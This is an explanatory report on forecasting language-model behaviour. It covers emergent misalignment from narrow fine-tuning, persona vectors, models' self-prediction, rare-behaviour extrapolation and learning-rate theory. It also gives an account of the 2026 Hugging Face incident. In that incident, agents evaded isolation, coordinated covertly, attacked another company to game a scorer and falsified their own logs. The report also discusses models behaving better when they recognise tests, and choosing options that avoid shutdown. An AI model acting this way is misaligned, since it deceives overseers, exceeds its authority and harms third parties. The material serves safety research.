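Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley's team told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and then trained a fresh copy on nearly 15,000 of the results, leaving out the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The new model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question was formatted like the training data. Other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for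 extreme sports, and their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

Experiments with more realistic training have had mixed results. Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on some coding exercises during reinforcement learning. It later tried to sabotage safety research when staff used it on a real codebase. OpenAI's researchers found that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

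### Whether anyone predicted it

The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the team's knowledge, no one had predicted this type of behaviour. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that implied it.

Before publishing, the team also showed a list of possible results, including the real ones, to researchers who did not know the outcome, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a later paper on the causes of the effect, describes this as a pre-registered survey of experts, meaning that the team set its plan before seeing the answers.

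Evans himself calls it "a little survey", though. Respondents rated a list of results instead of forecasting from a description of the training, and they may have rated an outcome as surprising because they had never thought about it. The survey is good evidence that the effect was not common knowledge, but it can't show that no existing idea implied it.

After publication, some people said the result was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who thought that training a model to undermine human interests in one area would naturally make it do so in others. Evans answered by pointing to the survey, which seems a better guide than these recollections because a result can easily seem obvious after people hear it.

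A *Nature* referee raised a more specific objection, based on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and others that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The referee argued that it was therefore no surprise if narrow training undid a model's safety in general. The team replied that its model gave harmful responses to people who had asked for nothing harmful. The jailbroken model used as a control supports this reply, since it had lost its refusals without becoming hostile.

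The closest thing to an advance warning may be the "Waluigi effect", which another referee mentioned. This is the speculation, discussed online since 2023, that a model trained to play a good character can easily flip to the opposite one. It included no prediction about which training data would cause the flip or how often the bad character would appear.

### A hostile character

The leading explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, including the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning it on code with undisclosed security flaws makes it more likely to imitate a malicious one. Evans argues that generally malicious characters are common in human writing, while a character who is malicious only about Python code and kind about everything else is very strange.

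A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could make the effect spread. It starts with a weight for each character and multiplies that weight by the chance that such a character would write each training example.

| | Helpful | Malicious in general | Malicious only in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Chance of writing each flawed answer | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
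| Weight after three examples | 0.000001 | 0.000512 | 0.00000512 |

After three examples, the generally malicious character is about 500 times as likely as the helpful one. It also remains 100 times as likely as the narrow one, however many examples follow, because both fit the data equally well. If the user asks for the flaw, a helpful character would supply it too, so the examples are no longer evidence against that character, which matches the result of the teaching control.

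But real models do not behave this neatly. After 6,000 examples, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions, so Evans describes the result as a mixture of characters. The explanation also depends on starting weights that nobody knows how to calculate from the original training text. Careless programmers also write insecure code and are presumably common in that text, so someone who knew only the general idea could have predicted a careless model as easily as a hostile one.

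In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the hostile character inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many simpler patterns called features. Fine-tuning on insecure code had strengthened a feature they named "toxic persona", which is associated with toxic speech. The other four most influential features mostly involved sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The model gave more misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened such features and fewer when they weakened them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features directly.

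OpenAI's team also mixed good examples into the bad data. Insecure code had to make up at least 75 per cent of the mixture to cause misalignment, but 25 per cent was enough for bad medical advice. Training the model afterwards on a few hundred good examples, even on another subject, largely restored its normal behaviour. The character explanation is compatible with these results, but nobody has used it to derive either percentage.

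*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives an explanation that does not depend on characters. Its experiments show that a model can learn to give only the narrow bad answers, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Ordinary training would therefore tend to find the general one. This could also be what sets the starting weights in the character explanation, so the two accounts may be compatible.

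### Estimating the change from the training data

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Arditi, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and others, describes a method that researchers can use to anticipate unwanted changes before fine-tuning a model, unlike a feature found by comparing the model before and after. The researchers instruct a model to be evil, record its average internal activity while it answers, and do the same after instructing it not to be evil. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, called a persona vector. They made others for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and for inventing facts.

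To examine a set of training data, they compare each answer in it with the answer the model would have given by itself:

expected shift = average of (a_data − a_own) · v

Here a_data is the model's internal activity on the training answer, a_own is its activity on its own answer, and the dot means taking the component along v, where v is scaled to length 1. If the result is well above zero, the data should push the model towards the trait. The researchers can calculate this before fine-tuning.

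The researchers tested the approach on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The shift along a vector during fine-tuning correlated with how strongly the finished model showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. The advance estimate also predicted which datasets would raise the trait most, including some with only narrow faults such as wrong mathematics. They could reduce the change by adding or subtracting the vector during training or afterwards.

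This method does predict a model's character from its training data, but it requires access to the model's internal activity and a trait that someone has already thought to measure. A developer with this tool in early 2025 would have had to suspect that training on insecure code might make a model evil. The last step, converting the shift into a rate of bad answers, is a statistical fit to results from earlier fine-tuning runs.

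### Adding an instruction during training

If the teaching control works because a request explains the bad code, developers should be able to protect a model by adding a similar request during training. Daniel Tan and others introduced this method, called inoculation prompting, in 2025. During fine-tuning, they add an instruction to behave badly in the way the data shows, such as an order to be malicious. The model can then produce the bad answers by following the instruction, without any change to its usual character. Afterwards they test the model without the instruction.

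According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this instruction reduced GPT-4.1-mini's rate of misaligned answers from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. Training on the same bad answers thus had very different effects depending on a sentence that no user would see. This supports the character explanation, which implies that such an instruction should help. But the explanation predicts only the direction of the change, and Tan's team could not have used it to predict a rate of 3 per cent rather than 10. Suitable prompts can also bring back much of the bad behaviour.

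### Replications and failures in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a large replication in May 2026. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Another AI model rated the alignment of their completions of 240 sentences on a scale from 0 to 10. Only two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts in both runs, and three more did so in one run. These are the drops in score for three of the models.

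| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |

The count of two depends partly on where the threshold is set, since Llama's first drop was almost as large as Qwen's. Llama's two runs differed even though only the random seed had changed, so chance limits forecasts here, as it did for the networks that learned to add.

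After training on insecure code, the effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the drop in score. But *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters after training on bad advice. Evans suspects that weaker models do not fully understand why undisclosed security flaws are harmful, but can more easily recognise bad medical advice.

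Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping earlier would have kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill and avoided significant misalignment. They conclude that developers can avoid the problem. Betley and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose coding skill kept improving after misalignment began to grow. The two teams used different models and tests, so a developer can't assume that stopping early will work on a new model.

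Another experiment fits poorly with the character explanation. If the effect depends on which characters appear in a model's original training text, then more text about well-behaved AI should make the model harder to corrupt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models trained on different mixtures of such text. The extra text made models better behaved at first, but after fine-tuning on any of three sets of bad advice, all four became misaligned, with comparably extreme answers. This does not refute the explanation, because the original text still contained plenty of malicious humans, but it does show that the explanation makes only loose predictions.

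In November Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items, eight models and 13 sets of training data. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in, for example, how often they deceived users or gave dangerous information. A single tendency towards evil would not produce such differences, although several separate personas might. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the variation may be due to chance. They also note that the competing explanations make different predictions, but researchers cannot yet test them against one another because the evidence for each comes from different models and data.

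### Forecasts made before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the most direct test of whether anyone can now foresee such effects. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. A forecaster had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular behaviour. The test cases paired the five strongest models with datasets that were new to the forecasting method.

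Leading language models did badly when the team simply asked them for a forecast. They scored an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.65, and guessing would score 0.5. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

The team's own method scored 0.80. An AI model first reads a sample of the dataset and rates how consistently it pushes towards each kind of bad behaviour. A simple formula combines four numbers: the rating for the behaviour being predicted, the highest rating for any behaviour, how often the predicted behaviour appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, and how often the model showed it before training. The formula relies mostly on the highest rating, which Chen and colleagues included because the character explanation implies that a strong push towards one vice should produce others. The highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of bad behaviours that later appeared.

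This is the closest the character explanation has come to successfully predicting results in advance. The researchers used it to decide what to look for in the data, and the resulting forecasts held up on new models and datasets. But the formula learned its weights from earlier fine-tuning runs, much as the random forest in the previous section learned from marked answers, so it is a statistical predictor that uses an idea from the explanation. The forecasts are also far from precise. About 22 per cent of the test cases showed an increase, so always forecasting a 22 per cent chance of an increase would give an average squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the method.

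The researchers wrote many of the datasets to produce a particular fault, or mixed known faults into ordinary data, which probably makes the faults easier to spot than unforeseen ones. They also measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations, models trained on the rest usually did better on those questions. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error.

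## Predicting what a finished model will choose to do

A developer can question a finished model as often as time and money allow, then try to predict its choices in untested situations. People predict each other's choices partly by guessing each other's beliefs. Someone who expects rain, for example, will probably take an umbrella and not water the garden, so knowing that one belief helps predict both choices.

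### One degree of belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a language model's degree of belief that something is true, is enough to predict the model's answers to many different prompts.

The researchers used three kinds of case, each with an unknown yes-or-no fact: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and whether one condition in a social science experiment produces a higher average than the other. They took 500 cases of each kind and gave nine models 16 prompts about every case. In three of the prompts, the models had to estimate how likely the fact was to be true. In the other 13, they had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

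Most of the decision prompts included a rule. One rule was to screen if the chance of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another was a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. A third counted a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test. All three favour acting when the chance of disease is above 20 per cent, so they are the same decision for anyone who wants the best average result.

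The main formula for decisions can be written as

odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of t)^b

where z is the degree of belief, t is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and b sets how sharply its choices change around that point. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). Suppose t is 0.2 and b is 2. For a patient with z at 0.1, the odds of z are 1/9 and the odds of t are 1/4, so their ratio is 4/9. Its square is about 0.2, which gives a 16 per cent chance that the model recommends screening. With z at 0.4, the chance is 88 per cent.

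Nobody can observe z directly, so Smolin and Wilder infer it. They first use some of the cases to estimate t and b for each prompt. For a new patient, they take the model's three answers about likelihood, calculate which values of z would make those answers probable, and use those values to predict the 13 decisions. They also predict the answers about likelihood from the decisions.

For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Of the three models whose decision thresholds the researchers compared in detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B, the smallest. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt presented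 the decision as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

In a harder test, the researchers fitted the formula to two kinds of case and two ways of wording the rule, then applied it to the third kind of case and the third wording. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models. A single question asking the best models for a numerical probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

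These results show that a strong model forms a consistent estimate and applies the rule it is given. They reveal less about what it would do without a rule, or when breaking a rule would help it finish a task. The method also needs some of the model's answers about a case before it can predict the rest.

Those answers can also vary between copies of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A belief inferred from one conversation is therefore a less reliable guide to the model's decisions in another.

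### What models say about their own conduct

If a model's stated probability predicts its decisions so well, a developer might hope to learn how it will behave by asking it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with nine sets of behavioural tests on 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Each set covers many situations. In the sycophancy set, for example, each situation is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict each rate and calculated the correlation, r, between the predicted and measured rates.

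The correlation measures whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose a model gives in on 10 per cent of history questions, 20 per cent of law questions and 30 per cent of physics questions. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 per cent would have an r of 1 despite being ten times too low, because they show where the model is weakest. Llama-3.3-70B predicted zero for every subject, which gives no such information, and Blandfort and Pawar score that prediction as 0.

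When the models had only a description of the situations, their claims about where they would misbehave were almost useless for finding out where they did. The average r was 0.04, and squaring r gives a rough measure of the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which here is less than 0.2 per cent.

The researchers compared this with a baseline that doesn't query the model. To predict how often one model gives in on law questions, they averaged the other models' measured rates on law questions. This baseline had an average r of 0.53, which corresponds to explaining about 28 per cent of the variation. The table gives the correlations for five of the tests.

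| Behaviour | Model's prediction from a description | Model's prediction after seeing the test questions | Other models' measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Giving in to objections | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Demographic bias | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Breaking policy as an agent (one of two tests) | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
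| Average over all nine | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Showing a model the exact test questions improved its predictions of its own behaviour, but apparently not because it knew anything special about itself. When the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's behaviour just as well (r = 0.28), and the other models' predictions about themselves predicted it even better (r = 0.35). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly describe how AI assistants tend to behave, which they could have learned from text about assistants.

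The predictions also flattered the models. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description put their own rate an average of 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. Leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behavior, though the margin of error allows for a small advantage. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior improved some predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the model had acted before fine-tuning.

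The baseline works well for behaviour that models share but fails where they differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that on the tests of breaking policy, about 97 per cent of the predictable variation is specific to the individual model. On one of those tests the baseline's correlation was slightly negative, so a developer would learn nothing useful about its own agent from testing other companies' agents.

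These findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. A model that estimates a patient's risk can use the same information to decide on screening. But it would need the results of many conversations to state how often it gives in to users across a whole subject, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network contains such a rate. A developer can ask a model for its estimate of the risk to learn whether it will recommend screening, but has to test the model to learn whether it will lie.

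### Extrapolating to rare acts

Testing works poorly for very rare acts, because a developer may try a few thousand prompts before release while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk from a much smaller sample, even when no test produces the act.

The team first measures each prompt's chance of producing the harmful output. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. The team can calculate such a small chance without a million attempts by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token of a particular harmful answer.

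The forecast uses only the most dangerous prompts. Let Q(n) be the chance of harm that one prompt in n equals or exceeds. It serves as an estimate of the worst prompt among n. Jones and colleagues assume that

−log₁₀ Q(n) = K/n^c

where K and c are constants. With more prompts, the left side shrinks and the worst chance rises. They estimate the constants by fitting a straight line to the ten highest results, after taking logarithms that turn this curve into a line. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels.

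Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in a hundred has at least a 1-in-100-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst has a 1-in-a-million chance. The left side is then 8 for n = 100 and 6 for n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by three-quarters. K is therefore 14.2 and c is 0.125, which gives the following.

| Prompts | −log₁₀ Q | Chance of harm from the worst prompt | Source |
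|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

The total risk can be high even if the risk from each prompt is low. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of drawing out the harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63 per cent.

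To check the method, the team generated large sets of prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecast the worst result from a small part of each set, and compared it with the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. Some of the misses were very large, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. Estimates that are too low are the more dangerous mistake for safety. The method gave too low a chance 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

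Jones and colleagues also forecast choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and multiple-choice questions in which a bad option gave the model more power, kept it from being switched off or moved its weights elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the error was 14 points.

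The forecasts reached at most about a thousand times the sample size, and the team's tests of the worst prompt stopped at 90,000 prompts, so the last row of the table above goes further than those tests. The team thinks the method would extend to billions of prompts, but checking this would be too expensive. The small and large samples also came from the same source, whereas prompts after release may differ in kind, because attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail and users find new uses for a model. Researchers also have to name a harmful act before they can measure its probability.

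### What earlier tests had shown before the Hugging Face attack

All of these difficulties arose when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

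ExploitGym measures capability, so OpenAI ran it without the protections it applies to its public products. OpenAI had no test of whether a model would break into systems outside its task, and according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it built one only after the incident. On that test, the model's tendency to break into such systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A correct forecast of how the agents would behave in July would therefore have been a poor forecast of how the same model would behave in a product, and vice versa.

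OpenAI had already seen warning signs. In late May, one team saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and they advised that the run could continue. After a more serious compromise of an internal system in early July, OpenAI repaired the system and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

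The training records contained other evidence, but nobody had looked for it. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had increased sharply. Some of these attempts had earned the model a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it has improved them since then with the benefit of hindsight.

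OpenAI's technical report calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Both descriptions seem fair. Someone who had seen all the evidence in June could reasonably have predicted that agents would again evade their restrictions and share what they found, but the evidence did not show how likely it was that hundreds of them would attack another company.

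OpenAI could also have identified the conditions that made trouble more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join in. These conditions are useful statistical predictors, but OpenAI worked them out after the event.

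A method like Jones and colleagues' would have struggled here even if OpenAI had chosen the right act to measure. Their formula for total risk assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting an illicit message board. If they cannot communicate, the formula gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one will start a board, and on average only one agent misbehaves. But if the others can find the board, that one agent can draw in hundreds. The formula can estimate the chance of the first act, but not how the other agents will respond.

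Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident "far more severe than I expected". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong after learning of the incident but before seeing the records. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The agents had quickly found a general way to produce the answers, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. She had also not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to try so hard to falsify their own records.

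### Tests that a model recognises

After the attack, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and tests to assess how its models behave. Bad results from such tests are easier to use than good ones. If a model exceeds its authority during a test, the developer knows it can do so in at least some conditions and has grounds to delay the release. If the model stays within its limits, the developer still has to ask whether it would do the same in real use.

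That question is harder to answer if the model can tell that it is being tested. A model that passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests very probably has a failure rate below 0.3 per cent, provided it behaves the same in real use. If it recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well on those, only the other 100 provide evidence about how it behaves elsewhere, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. If it recognises all 1,000, the tests set no limit. The developer sees a perfect score in all three cases and usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised.

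Extrapolation does not correct for a model that is more careful during tests than in real use. The method for forecasting rare acts extends a line through the most dangerous test results, so the line would reflect that extra care. Running more of the same tests would make the forecast more precise but no more relevant to real use.

Blandfort and Pawar ran into this difficulty. On their tests of agents, several leading models behaved almost the same way in every situation, which left too little variation to predict. The models may really be safe in those situations, or they may have recognised well-known public tests. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot tell which from their comparisons.

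Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned at length about how ExploitGym would score them, and tried to alter the records of their own actions to make cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, although OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators rarely saw one trying to deceive people. But people read these transcripts too, and anyone using them to predict a model's behaviour has to be able to trust them.

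The agents made much of this effort because, after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the answers they already had would have earned full marks. To predict the attack, a forecaster would have had to foresee both this false belief and what the agents would do because of it.

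## The 2026 proposal for a mechanics of learning

Forecasters can often do well with a trend or a statistical fit, but neither derives a result from how a model is built and trained. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory that can derive such results is emerging. The 14 researchers, from Berkeley, Harvard, Stanford and other institutions, call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that explain motion. During training, gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights, much as forces move an object through physical space. The data, the task and the network's design determine those gradients.

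The proposal calls for a theory that starts from the rules of training and makes numerical predictions about the course of training, the network's internal activity, its final weights and its performance. It doesn't claim to have one yet. *Learning mechanics*, an announcement by Imbue, the company where Simon works, states that no unified framework yet predicts the behaviour of trained networks from first principles. The case for optimism rests on five kinds of partial success, each with a parallel in the history of physics.

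### Networks simple enough to solve

Physicists learned much about atoms from hydrogen, whose equations they could solve exactly. Deep learning theorists have similarly solved the deep linear network, which leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers, so its output is the input multiplied by one set of weights after another. It still learns in a nonlinear way, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others.

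In the smallest case the output is a·b·x and the right answer is k·x. If a and b start out equal and the training steps are tiny, the product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(k − u)

Learning is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches k. Suppose a network must learn two separate patterns, one with a strength k of 4 and the other of 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. The strong pattern is half learned at time 1.04, when the weak one has reached less than 1 per cent of its strength. The weak one is half learned at time 3.45.

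In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that larger linear networks also learn patterns one at a time, strongest first, if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights suit the task. A theorist can therefore calculate the whole course of learning before training begins, including sudden improvement after a long plateau. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. But a linear network cannot learn to multiply two of its inputs, and nobody has found a general solvable model of networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their data.

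### Networks of infinite size

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by imagining an infinite number of particles, yet it describes real gases well. Theorists treat a network's width, the number of units in each layer, the same way. They let the width grow without limit and shrink the starting weights so that the values inside the network don't become too large.

How the network then learns depends on how much theorists shrink the last layer. If they divide it by the square root of the width, each weight hardly moves during training, but the many tiny changes together alter the output a great deal. Theorists call this regime "lazy", and they can calculate the network's expected error in advance. If they divide by the width itself, the weights have to move further, and the network's internal features adapt to the data. This regime is called "rich". Simon and colleagues compare the lazy regime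 to metal that bends and springs back under a small force, and the rich regime to metal whose internal structure changes under a large one.

They illustrate the difference by repeating an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and others, in which a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network of three. Changing only the multiplier on the larger network's output changed what it learned. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the larger network learned the smaller one's structure, as its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used.

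The lazy regime is easier to solve but less realistic, because most useful networks learn new features. Fine-tuning may be an exception, since some evidence suggests that language models stay close to the lazy regime when developers train them further. If so, the theory would be more relevant to the kind of training that made GPT-4o hostile, though the paper reports no prediction of such an effect.

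The use of limits also assumes that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, as the grid in a weather model approximates continuous air. The paper calls this the Discretization Hypothesis and says that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. It would be false if being small gave networks a general advantage they could not get any other way.

### The stability limit of training

Researchers first found other regularities by measurement, as they did the scaling laws for loss. Theorists have partly explained one of these, about how sharply the loss can curve before training becomes unstable.

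Imagine the loss as a bowl with curvature c. A weight at distance x from the bottom has a loss of ½cx², and the slope there is cx. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηcx, which leaves

new distance = (1 − ηc)·x

If ηc is less than 2, the distance shrinks with every step. If it is more than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the weight farther away on the other side. Training in this bowl is therefore stable only while the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1.

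| Curvature | Multiplier at each step | Distance after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 117 |

A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness while training three types of network to classify small photographs. At each learning rate η they tried, it rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value.

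If the loss were a perfect bowl, training would diverge with the curvature even slightly above the limit. In a real network, though, the curvature changes as the weights move. A simple example is the loss ½yx², where x and y are weights and y is also the curvature in the x direction. The slope in the y direction is ½x², so y barely changes while x is near zero but is pushed down when x swings widely. If y starts at 21 and x at 2, with a learning rate of 0.1, x swings to −2.2, 2.4, −2.5 and 2.6. Over those four steps y falls to 19.96, just below the limit of 20, and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, training keeps pushing the curvature back up, so it hovers around the limit.

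Alex Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022. Cohen's team later described the weights' whole path through training as a smooth average with oscillations on top, and their predictions closely matched experiments.

This is closer to Newton's achievement than any scaling law is. The limit of 2/η comes from a short derivation with no fitted constants, and anyone who follows it can predict the effect of a different training recipe. For example, halving the learning rate should double the sharpness at which training settles. But the derivation explains only why sharpness stops rising. Theorists can prove that sharpness rises in linear networks, but they cannot yet explain the rise quantitatively in realistic ones. The most complete results also assume that every step uses all the training data, whereas developers of large models use a small batch at each step.

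Users of the model don't care about sharpness either. Some researchers think that networks do better on new data when they settle where the loss is flatter. In *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay, a researcher in the field is suspicious of this idea and guesses that flatness stands in for some more fundamental property that nobody has identified.

### Settings that carry over from small networks to large ones

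The stability limit helps explain what a learning rate does, but a developer also has to choose one. If it is too low, training wastes computing power, and if it is too high, training may fail. Developers can try dozens of values on a small network, but the best one is usually wrong for a large network, where trying that many would take too much computing power.

A simplified calculation shows why. Each unit in a network adds up n inputs, multiplied by n weights. Suppose the inputs are about 1 in size and a training step moves every weight by η in whichever direction helps, which is roughly what the usual training methods for language models do. All n changes push the sum the same way, so it shifts by about ηn. With η at 0.001, a unit with 100 inputs shifts by 0.1. A unit with 10,000 inputs shifts by 10, which could wipe out what it has learned. To get the same shift of 0.1 at both sizes,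 the developer has to divide a fixed number by the width:

η = η₀/n

Here η₀ is 0.1, which gives a learning rate of 0.001 for the narrow network and 0.00001 for the wide one. The starting weights need to shrink more slowly than the learning rate as n grows. They are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of n.

In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the corresponding rules for all the layers of a network. They found that, as the width grows, every scaling that keeps the network's values bounded and still lets it learn has one of two outcomes. The internal features either stay nearly fixed, as in the lazy regime, or continue to change during training. Their recipe for the second outcome is called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP.

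A year later Yang and colleagues tested it by training transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, at several widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under standard scaling, but with μP nearly the same base rate was best at every width. A developer could therefore tune a small network and use the result on a large one. Researchers have since extended the method to networks with more layers.

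A developer could also find the best learning rate without the theory, by testing several widths and extending the trend. But the theory gives a reason for the rule, so a researcher can work out how the rule should change with the design. The theory doesn't fully explain its own success, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. The proof concerns widths approaching infinity, but the method is useful only because the best settings stop changing at much smaller widths, and theorists have only begun to work out why. The theory also predicts only a good setting for a training run, which is far from predicting the trained model's abilities.

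### Different networks that learn similar things

Simon and colleagues present evidence that networks are more alike than their designs suggest. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave the same random noise to image generators with different architectures, which produced nearly identical pictures. If every network worked in its own way, theorists would need a separate theory for each.

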